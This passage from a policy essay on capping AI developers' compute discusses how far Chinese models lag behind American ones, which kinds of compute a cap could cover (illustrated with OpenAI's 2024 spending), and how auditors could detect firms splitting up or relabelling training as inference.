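Despite the shortage, Chinese models have not fallen far behind. Epoch AI finds that they have trailed American ones by 4 to 14 months since 2023, with an average of 7. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites a Stanford report that puts the performance gap at 2.7 per cent. Both findings can be true, since a lag of several months can correspond to a small difference in scores. The lag also depends on the skill. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page put Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models.

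A seven-month lag is consistent with developers having perhaps a tenth of the compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year and software improves tenfold, the combined effect is like having 50 times as much compute each year. A developer with a tenth of the compute and equally good software would then be about seven months behind. If software improved threefold a year instead, the lag would be about ten months.

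The Chinese experience is therefore weaker evidence of substitution than it first appears. Chinese developers may have kept up with American software, partly by copying it, while their lack of compute still held them back. Epoch AI also doubts that efficiency can fully make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. No one knows how small the lag would have been without the controls.

Chinese developers also had a leader to copy. A capped developer at the frontier would not, so substitution would probably help it less.

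### What the cap should cover

A regulator can leave fewer substitutes free by covering more kinds of compute, but each extension creates new problems.

| Compute that the cap covers | What developers can still expand | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Single training runs | Experiments, synthetic data, inference | Leaves most R&D compute free |
| All R&D compute | Inference for customers, staff, human-written data | The regulator has to separate R&D from other uses |
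| All compute | Staff, human-written data | Developers can cut services to customers instead of research |

OpenAI's 2024 spending shows how these caps differ. A cap that cut spending on final runs to a quarter would have freed about $360 million for other research. A cap at half its R&D compute would have limited spending on that compute to $2.5 billion, however many customers OpenAI served. A cap at half its total compute would have allowed $3.4 billion. If OpenAI had served no customers, it could have spent all of that on R&D, keeping 68 per cent of its R&D compute.

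Few developers would give up all their customers, since they need the revenue. But a developer that expected a decisive lead might give up some, and the public would then lose services while research continued. The AI Futures Project proposes minimum inference shares, which would prevent this.

A cap on developers' total compute would also leave many of the world's chips uncapped. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the global supply at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. If the cap applied only to those five, other companies could sell them synthetic data or the results of experiments.

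Calero's combination of an R&D cap and a limit on single runs best fits the aim of slowing both algorithmic progress and the growth of models. The R&D cap would have to include the internal inference that developers use for research, or they could replace experiments and research staff with AI systems at no extra charge.

### What auditors could check

In the worked example, a firm that wants 100 units and has an allowance of 25 would owe no surcharge if it split into four firms that each used 25 units. The regulator can prevent this by counting the four firms as one group, but that doesn't cover an independent contractor that runs experiments for a developer, so the regulator also has to ask who directs the work and who benefits from it.

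Calero's rule for counting R&D compute would partly address developers' use of inputs outside the cap, because it also covers a company's spending on other companies' models. Some cases remain unclear, such as a model the company uses for its own finances. If the cap applied to single training runs, the regulator would also need a record for each model, so that a second company couldn't continue training it with a new compute allowance.

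Relabelling training as inference is harder to detect. Calero's check subtracts inference from total compute, so it needs reliable figures for both. Auditors could compare what a company's chips could produce with its internal job records, and compare the inference it claims with bills and the amount of text customers received.

The subtraction magnifies errors. If a company uses 100 units of compute and reports 70 for customers, its R&D use appears to be 30. A 5 per cent error in the customer figure is 3.5 units, which changes the R&D estimate by about 12 per cent. Near the cap, an error of that size could decide whether the company owes a surcharge.

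Auditors would therefore need to look inside the company as well as at its totals. The AI Futures Project thinks staff interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough if the penalties were severe. It also suggests using AI systems as auditors, because their memory could be wiped afterwards to better protect the company's secrets. For agreements between countries, it would add monitoring equipment on data centre networks, since a government could hide computing more effectively than a company.
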